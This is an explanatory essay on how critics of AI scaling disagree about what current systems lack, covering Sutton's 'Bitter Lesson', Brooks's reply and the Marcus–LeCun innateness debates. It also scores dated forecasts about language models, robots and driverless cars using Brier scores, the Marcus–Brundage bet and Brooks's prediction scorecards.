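How reliable a robot must be depends on its job. Goldberg says a warehouse can tolerate a failure rate of several percent because someone picks up the dropped boxes at the end of the day. A home robot carrying a tray of hot soup to an elderly person, his other example, would have to be more reliable.

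## Do the critics agree with one another?

Critics of scaling still disagree about what AI is missing. Yann LeCun raised the question in November 2018 while arguing with Gary Marcus on Twitter, in a post that The Next Web reproduced. He wrote that AGI hadn't arrived, so it was "quite obvious to everyone that we are missing something", and that the interesting question was "precisely what".

| Critic | What is missing | Proposed remedy | Attitude to built-in human knowledge |
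|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Operations over variables | Neurosymbolic systems | AI needs more of it |
| LeCun | A world model | JEPA, with planning | A "necessary evil" |
| Sutton | Goals and learning from experience | Continual reinforcement learning | Fine in principle, harmful in practice |
| Chollet | Efficient learning of new skills | Program search guided by neural networks | Acceptable if declared and counted |
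| Sutskever | Generalisation as good as a person's | A learning method he hasn't disclosed | Perhaps a few simple drives |
| Brooks | Touch, in robots | Recording touch and preparing the signal | Every success has relied on it |
| Goldberg | Robot data | Narrow paid jobs that produce data | Useful until the data arrive |

Sutskever's entry in the last column rests on an anecdote he told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever*, about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man stayed articulate and could solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever suspects that evolution hard-coded part of people's "value function", the sense of how well things are going that lets a learner correct itself before the final result. He also thinks a model might get this from pretraining, so he isn't committed to building it in.

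Transformer suggests that the sceptics are all convinced that evolution gave human minds some basic ingredient that training on text can't recreate. This describes Marcus well, but Goldberg's main complaint is a shortage of data. The critics disagree most sharply about how much knowledge people should build into a machine.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and "A Better Lesson"

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that methods that can use ever more computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge. The available computation hardly changes during a single research project, so adding knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program, and at first it helps. But as computation gets cheaper, the hand-built knowledge eventually holds the program back, and a simpler method overtakes it.

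In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract.

Sutton also draws the stronger conclusion that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects or symmetries, and build only methods that would let a machine discover such things. He thinks the contents of minds are too complex to write down.

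But his own account of computer vision includes an exception, because he says modern networks still use convolution. Suppose a network layer has one output for each pixel of a 100-by-100 image. If every output has its own connection to every pixel, the layer has 100 million weights to learn. A convolutional layer might compute each output from a 3-by-3 patch, using the same nine weights everywhere, so whatever it learns about an edge in one corner also applies in the others. Engineers build this in because they know objects can appear anywhere in a picture. Sharing weights in this way also let Marcus's small network copy a final 1 it had never seen.

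Brooks's first objection in *A Better Lesson*, his reply published six days later, concerns convolution. He wrote that making a network learn that objects can move around would multiply the computation needed many times over. He also mentioned a vision network that read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit. People don't make that mistake because they know stop signs are red, but the network couldn't reliably tell an object's colour from the pixels, which change with the light. Collecting and labelling more pictures might fix this, but Brooks called that "sleight of hand", since people would still be supplying the knowledge through the labels.

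Brooks's other objections were mostly about the resources required. People have to design a suitable network for each problem, and only large companies can afford the biggest training runs. Self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computation, while a brain uses 20. Moore's law was also slowing. He concluded that researchers should compare everything each solution requires, including human ingenuity.

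Some of these objections have held up better than others. Computation has continued to get cheaper, so the slowing of Moore's law mattered less than Brooks expected, but he was right that the expense would shut out university departments. The evidence on convolution partly supports both men. Later vision networks did well without it, as Sutton's argument would predict, but they needed a great many images. By then convolution had been useful for about three decades, which is longer than Sutton's phrase "helps in the short term" suggests.

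Sutton and Brooks are also partly talking about different things. Sutton objects to building knowledge of the subject, such as chess strategy or phonemes, into AI systems, while Brooks is talking about all human ingenuity, including the design of the learning method. Sutton doesn't deny that designing the method takes ingenuity. He says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) that "you need fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation.

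Brooks later extended his argument to language models, which receive text already cut into tokens and turn each token into a long vector (12,288 numbers in GPT-3). This example is weaker than convolution, because engineers decided to use tokens but didn't specify what any of them meant. As Brooks explains, an algorithm chooses the tokens from statistics, and training sets the numbers in the vectors.

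### Which side of the lesson are language models on?

Supporters of scaling often cite Sutton's essay in favour of language models, but Sutton calls these models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They use enormous computation, but they get their knowledge from text people wrote, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

This makes the lesson hard to use as a forecast. Readers will expect pretraining on the internet to win if they count it as a general learning method, but to lose if they count it as a way of putting in human knowledge. The essay doesn't settle which description is right.

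The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed a compromise in which researchers start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. In Patel's *Richard Sutton* interview (2025), Sutton accepted that nothing rules this out in principle, but said that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad". He suggested that researchers get attached to the human knowledge, though he admitted he was speculating about the reason. His best example is Go, where the version of DeepMind's program that learned without human games beat the versions that had studied them. But the systems that produced the proofs of 2026 started from human text, and reinforcement learning has so far added to what they learned from it. Sutton would answer that mathematics is a special case.

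### The debates over innateness

Marcus and LeCun had debated the same issue at New York University in October 2017. The announcement, NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, described it as a "nature-nurture" debate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, later put the question as a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

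Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and only a minimal a, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward.

Marcus proposed ten things to build in, drawn from his own work and from Elizabeth Spelke's research on infants. They included representations of objects, operations over variables, causality, places and paths, and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. When pressed by the moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, LeCun said that none of the ten needed to be innate.

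One of the ten was translational invariance, the principle that a thing stays the same when it moves. Convolution builds this principle into a network. LeCun was famous for developing convolutional networks, and Marcus points out that LeCun's 1989 paper called for prior knowledge of the task.

LeCun explained his position more fully four months later, in a discussion with the linguist and computer scientist Christopher Manning at Stanford. According to the moderator, Abigail See (2018), LeCun called structure a "necessary evil" because any assumption is wrong for some of the data. He claimed a network without the built-in structure would work as well but take longer to train, and guessed that convolutional networks might be obsolete within ten years. Manning called structure a "necessary good" that lets a system learn more from less data. He thought language networks should be recursive,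 like language, though he conceded that such networks had produced mixed results.

Language models have since mostly supported LeCun's position on built-in structure. Transformers have no grammatical trees built in, and the small network trained on Othello moves developed a representation of the board without being given one. But Manning's point about data still stands, since language models need far more text than a child hears. Built-in structure may be unnecessary for a company that can obtain that much text, but it may still be valuable in robotics, where data are scarce.

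Marcus's main example was AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind said had started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. Marcus replied that DeepMind had built in the rules, the board, convolution and a procedure for searching through possible moves. It had also built in a way to use the fact that a Go position stays equivalent when rotated, and left this out of the chess version, where that isn't true. DeepMind's earlier system for Atari games had much less built in, and Marcus reasoned that it probably couldn't have mastered Go. He suspected that DeepMind had tried this and not reported the failure, but he offered no evidence.

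Sutton felt that the same research vindicated him. He counts search as a general method that turns computation into better play, whereas Marcus counts it as innate machinery, so the result is consistent with both views. Removing the built-in parts one at a time would be more informative. Marcus acknowledged that nobody had looked systematically for the kinds of innate knowledge that help across many problems, and that what AGI needs was an open question.

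Marcus and Sutton are closer than their slogans suggest, since both would let a robot start with some knowledge. Marcus remarks that a robot could leave the factory already able to walk, much as a baby ibex on a cliff is better off not learning everything by falling. Sutton expects owners to copy an experienced robot and let the copy keep learning. He wants the initial knowledge to come from an earlier learner, while Marcus would also let the designer supply it.

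### Which remedies conflict?

Several of the diagnoses could be true together, since a system might lack both a world model and the ability to keep learning. LeCun and Sutton both hope for a machine that learns a model of the world and plans with it. Sutton says the field has no example of this yet, but V-JEPA 2 did it for simple arm movements. Sutton's co-founder, Khurram Javed, narrows that claim to cover only models that use abstractions the system has discovered for itself.

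Other remedies are incompatible. Marcus wants developers to build representations of objects and space into their systems, whereas Sutton's essay lists objects and space among the things they shouldn't build in. Sutton also calls synthetic data "a big mistake", because the world is far more complex than any simulator anyone could write, but Goldberg's company trained its sorting robots partly in simulation. Finally, Sutton wants each weight to have its own learned rate of change, and Javed says that to use such algorithms, developers would need to train a new model from scratch rather than add them to an existing one.

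Marcus cites Sutton's keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS conference as a sign that the field is coming to accept his view. The keynote supports their shared claim that scaling language models isn't enough, but it doesn't support neurosymbolic AI, which Sutton thinks is probably a mistake. Even the support for the shared claim is weaker than a list of famous names suggests, because each critic's doubts depend on his own account of what language models lack. If Sutton is wrong that a system must have goals from the start, he loses much of his reason for doubting language models, and his agreement with Marcus is no longer well founded.

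### Could one critique be true without the other?

Brooks and Marcus are both pessimists, but they disagree about what language models have achieved. Brooks says that the models' ability with language exceeded anything people expected, but that they still make things up. Marcus says they never became reliable enough.

Brooks's argument about robots depends on the success of large-scale learning for language, which is one of his three examples of learning that worked once engineers had prepared the signal. If Marcus is right, Brooks loses that example, but his conclusion might become more likely, since robot companies expect large-scale learning to work for hands partly because it worked for language.

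The significance of Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap similarly depends on what language models gained from their training data, because the gap is measured against the amount of that data. If that much data didn't give language models real understanding, a robot with as much data might still fall short.

Neither critique implies the other, though. Language models could reason well while robots still lacked touch and varied data, and robots with narrow skills and careful engineering could become useful in factories while language models remained unreliable. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are therefore evidence against the idea that language models can't reason, but hardly evidence about whether a robot can find keys at the bottom of a bag. Likewise, a robot that turns a key without touch sensors is evidence against Brooks's critique but not Marcus's.

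LeCun links generative AI and robotics more closely, because he blames the weaknesses of both on the lack of a world model. If vision-language-action models became good at unfamiliar chores without anything like JEPA, that would count against his diagnosis in both fields.

### Do weak robots disprove "general" intelligence?

LeCun also uses robots as evidence that today's AI isn't general. In a reply to Elon Musk, for example, he said that no robot came close to an eight-year-old. Whether this shows that today's AI isn't AGI depends on the definition. Under ARC Prize's definition, a system must be able to acquire any skill a human can, which presumably includes clearing a table. The definitions used by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and by the Cybernews survey cover only intellectual tasks, so a robot's clumsiness isn't evidence against AGI in their sense.

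LeCun could reply that robots are clumsy because they can't predict the results of their actions, and that the same fault should show up in office work that requires planning. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but robots also fail because of poor hands and missing sensors. Teleoperation could help separate these causes. If a person operating the same robot remotely, with only the information its controller receives, can clear the table and the controller can't, the hardware isn't the cause of the failure. LeCun would still need to show that the controller's fault also affects AI systems doing office work.

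### What would connect the two fields?

Some robots already use language models, which is one connection between the two fields. Better pretraining could reduce the robot data a vision-language-action model needs, though the robot might also inherit the language model's mistakes. If the help Anthropic saw from the strongest language models grows as they improve, robots should start to catch up, and forecasts for the two fields will no longer be independent.

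AI systems could also speed up robotics research without running on the robots. Javed objects to simulators partly because engineers have to build them, compare them with reality and correct the differences. A capable programming agent could do much of that work, so simulation would need less human labour even if robots learned as they do now.

Physical trials limit how much agents can speed up robotics. If computer work takes up half of a project and agents make it ten times faster, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times as fast, because robots still have to practise and people still have to pick up dropped objects. The gain could be smaller still for dexterity, since Brooks thinks robots will need better touch sensing than any laboratory has yet built.

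## How have forecasts about language models turned out?

Dated predictions are easier to settle than general arguments about what AI lacks. Gary Marcus, who claims one of the better records, counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct in a review of that year. How impressive that is depends on how easily the predictions could have failed.

### How to score a forecast

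A forecast is easy to score if it has a deadline, a test that both sides accept and a probability. Most public forecasts about AI lack at least one of these. Aidan McLau's was an exception. He gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2025. Taylor marks this as false in *2025 in AI predictions*. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, less than eleven months after the deadline.

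The usual measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully confident wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. McLau's forecast scores 0.36. Forecasters can expect their best score by giving the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect to score 0.21 on average by saying so, but 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%.

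A forecaster gains very little by predicting what nearly everyone expects. If the public gives an event a 95% chance, a forecaster who says 99% and is right beats the public by only 0.0024. If the public is split evenly, a forecaster who says 80% and is right beats it by 0.21, nearly 90 times as much.

Marcus gave no probabilities. If "high confidence" meant 95%, his one miss in seventeen would give him an average score of 0.055, practically the same as the 0.057 of a reader who gave each prediction 90%. If he meant 99%, the miss would make his score slightly worse than that reader's.

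### Forecasts from both sides

The table includes critics and optimists. Geoffrey Hinton shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
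|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | AI will outdo radiologists, so people should stop training them | 5 years, perhaps 10 | Wrong about the job |
| LeCun, 2022 | Even "GPT 5000" won't learn that an object moves with the table under it | None ("never") | Wrong within about a year |
| Marcus, December 2022 | GPT-4's hallucinations "will still be common, and easily induced" | GPT-4's release | Right |
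| Marcus, March 2024 | No major advance beyond GPT-4 | End of 2024 | Right, at least until OpenAI announced o3 in December |
| Musk, April 2024 | "AI that is smarter than any one human" | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Marcus, New Year 2025 | "We will not see artificial general intelligence this year" | End of 2025 | Right |
| Marcus, New Year 2025 | Valuations of major AI companies may start to fall | End of 2025 | Wrong |
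| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | End of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Musk, 2025 | Superintelligence by "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not by his own definition |
| Marcus, for 2026 | People will remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble | None | Valuations kept rising |

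### Marcus's lists

In *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*, Marcus (2022) guaranteed that "minds will be blown", but he also made seven "dark predictions", most of which came true. GPT-4 made strange errors, invented facts, reasoned unreliably and could not drive a car or run a household robot. It also did not solve the problem of aligning AI with human values, though hardly anyone thought it would.

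His fourth prediction was that developers would not be able to connect GPT-4's output reliably to a database or virtual assistant. This was partly right about GPT-4 but no longer holds, because coding agents now depend on software that reads a model's output and acts on it. His seventh prediction, that AGI will need more structure and built-in knowledge than scaling provides, is still unresolved.

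Marcus later reissued the list for GPT-5 by replacing the model's name and trimming a few lines, as he admits in *What to Expect When You're Expecting*. He could reuse it because words like "common" and "reliable" set no threshold. A new model could make a tenth as many errors and the prediction would still hold.

Marcus's specific examples have held up less well. For Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander gave an advanced version of GPT-3 questions that GPT-2 had failed. He also tried a similar question each time, in case OpenAI had patched the original. He reports in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that newer models quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that some examples had been fixed, but said "the general problems have not". Both could be right, but Marcus's claim is hard to test if no corrected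 example counts against it.

Marcus's list for 2024 was riskier. He expected many models at about GPT-4's level, no big advance beyond them, a price war, little lasting advantage for any company, no solution to hallucinations, limited corporate adoption and modest profits. Many people predicted that GPT-5 would arrive that year, and it didn't. In his review, Marcus puts "a possible asterisk" on o3, which OpenAI announced in December but hadn't released. He also says he was "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large funding round, and it raised one at a valuation of over $150 billion.

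One of the seventeen high-confidence entries for 2025 repeats three earlier predictions, and two others concern robots and driverless cars. Here are the remaining fourteen:

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome | Could it easily have failed? |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI | Right | No |
| No system does more than 4 of the 10 tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage | Right, Taylor agrees | Possibly |
| Little or no profit from AI models | Mostly right | Possibly |
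| Little US regulation; safety institutes without legal power (2 entries) | Right | No |
| Continued unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors (3 entries) | Right | No |
| Agents overhyped and unreliable outside narrow uses | Mostly right | Possibly |
| OpenAI previews products long before release | Hard to judge | No |
| Few if any radiologists replaced | Right | No |
| Copyright lawsuits continue | Right | No |
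| Power use rises, with little disclosure | Probably right | No |
| AI replaces under 10% of workers | Right | No |

So his count of sixteen is plausible, though he doesn't name the exception. Most of the predictions were safe. Even the one about agents matched what the optimists expected, since *AI 2027* also described the agents of 2025 as impressive but unreliable.

Marcus put his riskier predictions in lower confidence tiers, and those turned out worse. With medium confidence, he suggested that valuations might start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's had risen to $500 billion by October.

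In his list of predictions for 2026, Marcus said that people would come to see 2025 as the peak of the bubble. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Marcus had allowed that valuations "may go up before they fall", so no one can call the prediction wrong without first setting a deadline for the fall. His forecast that work on world models would escalate looks right, given that AMI Labs raised a billion dollars in March. He also expected his predictions to be less accurate than the previous year's, because the field had become more open to new ideas.

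Another sceptic, Remmelt, accepted a clearer test. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, he bet $5,000 against $25,000 that the market would crash by the end of 2026. (His opponent, also called Marcus, is a different person.) A crash required two of the following: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. Both AI companies' revenues are far above those limits, so Remmelt has almost certainly lost.

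### LeCun's table and Hinton's radiologists

Yann LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022 that everyone knows an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text in the world explained this, so even a "GPT 5000" trained only on text would never learn it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 handled such questions with ease a year after LeCun's prediction.

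LeCun may have been right that nobody had written the fact down, but a model can infer it from thousands of sentences about trays, carts and spilled drinks. His interview has since put the explanation into text, so a test of a newer model would need a different example. The failed forecast shows that he underestimated what text contains, but it doesn't refute his broader view that intelligence needs grounding.

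Hinton made the opposite mistake about vision models. He said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The ten years ended in November 2026. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, which used AI widely, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He still thought he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

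Radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and decide which scans to order. A model could read most scans better than a person and still be unable to do the rest of the job, so even a correct forecast about image analysis would have been a poor guide to radiologists' employment.

### Musk and Amodei

Musk forecast that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, and Marcus challenged him to a bet. Marcus writes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh then offered to raise the bet to $10 million. Taylor grades the forecast "mostly false", because models were already better than people at some things and much worse at others.

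In 2025 Musk predicted that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", would arrive that year or "next year for sure". In November 2026 he announced that it had arrived. But METR reported the same month that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so they don't meet his definition if "anything" means every task.

Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor calls this false "in the relevant sense", and doesn't accept lines of code as a relevant measure. Even by that measure, Amodei's own company missed his deadline. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, eight months after the deadline. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so his forecast was much more accurate about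 the direction of change than its timing.

### Grading AI 2027

A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team wanted AI 2027 to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Comparing the pace of events with the scenario's timeline therefore makes more sense than counting its correct predictions.

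In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project assesses its own forecasts. It estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, OpenAI's valuation reached a level in October that the group had expected in June. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories raises the figure to 75%, but seven of the fifteen predictions concern computing power.

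Some of AI Futures Project's forecasts were much more accurate than others. By mid-2025, the best SWE-bench Verified score had risen by less than a fifth of the predicted amount, while revenue slightly beat the forecast. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the team's central trajectory, or 0.66 times the pace on the team's original graph, which contained an error. The team also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. It explains that it made this estimate before METR published a trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI.

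In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue during 2026. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined $100 billion, so at least one of them had $50 billion or more. But the company's valuation in the scenario is $2.5 trillion, well above what OpenAI was seeking in September.

In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an earlier forecast covering the next five years, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as almost entirely right. Its errors included predicting that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, three years later than it did, and that AI propaganda would increase, which didn't happen.

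### What groups of forecasters expected

The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people from November 2024 to January 2025, according to its *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025). Most respondents were early in their careers, and as a group they were more optimistic about AI progress than almost anyone else, yet only half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. This is good evidence that anyone who ruled out AGI in 2025 deserves little credit for it.

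The table gives the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
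| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, but some respondents were helped by OpenAI's announcement of o3 while the survey was open. The model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to almost 72%. Epoch AI was puzzled that SWE-bench scores then stopped short of 88% and doubted that faulty questions were the cause, but OpenAI's later audit suggests they were at least partly responsible.

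Forecasters underestimated revenue by almost a factor of two. Their starting figure was several months old, and the companies were probably earning about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Even tripling that gives only $19 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold.

Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

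People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well at forecasting AI progress as people who expected them later, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. A good forecast of next year's test scores is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster's date for AGI is right.

Ajeya Cotra, who has long forecast AI progress, scored her own forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. For 2025, she had overestimated most benchmarks and predicted $17 billion in combined revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Her revenue forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion, which will probably be too low, because OpenAI and Anthropic alone had nearly reached it by July. Her forecast of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index looks better, as GPT-6 Astra had reached 167 by September. She was also about 80% confident that AI wouldn't be able to write a publishable paper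 for a top mathematics or computer science venue from scratch in 2026, but OpenAI's disproof in May of Erdős's conjecture about distances between points probably qualifies.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts alongside "superforecasters", most of whom, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. There were earlier signs of this in its 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. The superforecasters' skill at forecasting elections and wars evidently didn't carry over to this question, as AI reached that standard in July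 2025, which gives Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts.

### What each side tends to get wrong

Critics have done worst when naming a particular task that language models can't learn, and when forecasting revenue. Contrary to what critics often argue, customers may pay for an unreliable product if they can check its output, as programmers can by testing code before using it. AI Futures Project quotes a report that Claude Code was earning at a rate of over $500 million a year by September 2025, months after its release.

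Optimists tend to predict general intelligence and the replacement of whole jobs too early. Taylor's list includes a prediction that the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. It also includes Miles Brundage's warning that AI capable of causing a very serious incident would probably arrive in 2025, which Taylor judges "likely false". Taylor points out that such lists are biased, because people who expect nothing dramatic seldom make memorable predictions about next year.

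Both sides overestimated some effects on society. Marcus says AI misinformation has spread but done less harm than he feared, and Kokotajlo found much the same with propaganda. AI Digest's forecasters expected over three times as much public concern as there was. Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. Epoch AI points to revenue as a possible counterexample, since it grew faster than either side expected.

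### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet with Marcus on 30 December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set ten tasks, shortened here:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh and summarise it accurately.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
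3. Write engaging biographies and obituaries without invented facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

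Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, using roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks per task. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. A panel of judges has broad discretion. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

If Brundage loses the bet, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. At those odds, a bettor in Brundage's position needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

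The bet was still open in December 2026. At the end of 2025, Taylor thought AI could perhaps do the reading task, but not any four of the ten tasks. Since then, GPT-6.2 has scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. This is some evidence that AI could do task 4, though the games in ARC-AGI-3 are much simpler than most commercial ones. The Lean proofs of 2026 are stronger evidence for task 10, which, under an amendment, requires converting proofs from 20 papers in different areas of mathematics with no failures.

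Brundage can win only if AI fails no more than two tasks, so it must complete at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks even if it does all the others. The Nobel task looks like his best chance, but it asks for "paradigm-shifting" discoveries. OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound might persuade some judges, while others could object that it supports an established theory instead of replacing one.

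## How have forecasts about robots and driverless cars turned out?

Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks out of their bet, but Rodney Brooks included them in the predictions, with dates attached, that he published on 1 January 2018. They covered self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and he promised to review them every January until 2050. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he concludes that they "held up pretty well" and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic.

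### "No earlier than"

Brooks labels most of the predictions NET, for "no earlier than". NET 2028 means something won't happen before 2028, BY 2031 means it will happen by then, and NIML ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050. When a date comes up, Brooks marks the prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. The table shortens his wording and includes the verdicts from a mid-year review in August 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

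| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2021 | Accurate |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Accurate, settled early |
| Driverless taxis with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points | NET 2032 | Open |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter | Lab demo NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No demo yet |
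| A robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | NET 2028 | Accurate, settled early |
| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demo NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | Accurate, settled early |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context | In use in 2025 | Too optimistic |

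A "no earlier than" (NET) prediction can fail only if the thing arrives early, so slow progress guarantees success. Only one of the 18 predictions in Brooks's table on cars says that something will happen by a given date. One of his NET predictions was that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of US sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so a prediction of "not before 2100" would have received the same mark.

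In 2018, though, Brooks's "not before" dates put him at odds with the industry. He keeps a chart of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of them had dates up to 2025, and by his reckoning none of those had come true by the start of 2026. He deserves credit for correctly disagreeing with the industry, though his "not before" dates don't show whether he knew how slow progress would be.

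Brooks sometimes treats his "no earlier than" (NET) dates as estimates of when something will arrive. In August he wrote that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots were "in real danger" because no laboratory had demonstrated one. A lack of progress can't endanger a NET prediction, which is wrong only if the robots arrive early. But if 2030 was his estimate of the arrival date, his worry is justified, and several of the predictions he marks as accurate were too optimistic.

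Predictions with a deadline are more informative. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as fulfilling that prediction. This is generous, because language models are deep learning, as is clear from his own account of how they work.

Brooks marked his prediction about a conversational agent as too optimistic because chatbots have no lasting memory beyond the text they are processing. A more lenient judge might have marked it correct, since software around the model can now save notes between sessions. Brooks doubts that apparent achievements are real, which makes him more likely to score his "no earlier than" (NET) predictions as correct but led him to mark this one as a miss.

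### The early verdicts

In August 2026 Brooks judged seven predictions before their dates had arrived. He marked the six NET ("no earlier than") predictions as right and the one BY ("by this date") prediction, about space tourism, as too optimistic.

He had good reason to settle the forecasts about elder care and package delivery. No robot had reliably done even one of the elder-care tasks in a demonstration, so a product that does several won't arrive before 2028. The delivery robots on some streets don't meet his description because someone at the restaurant loads the food, the customer comes out to fetch it, and a remote operator takes over when the robot gets stuck.

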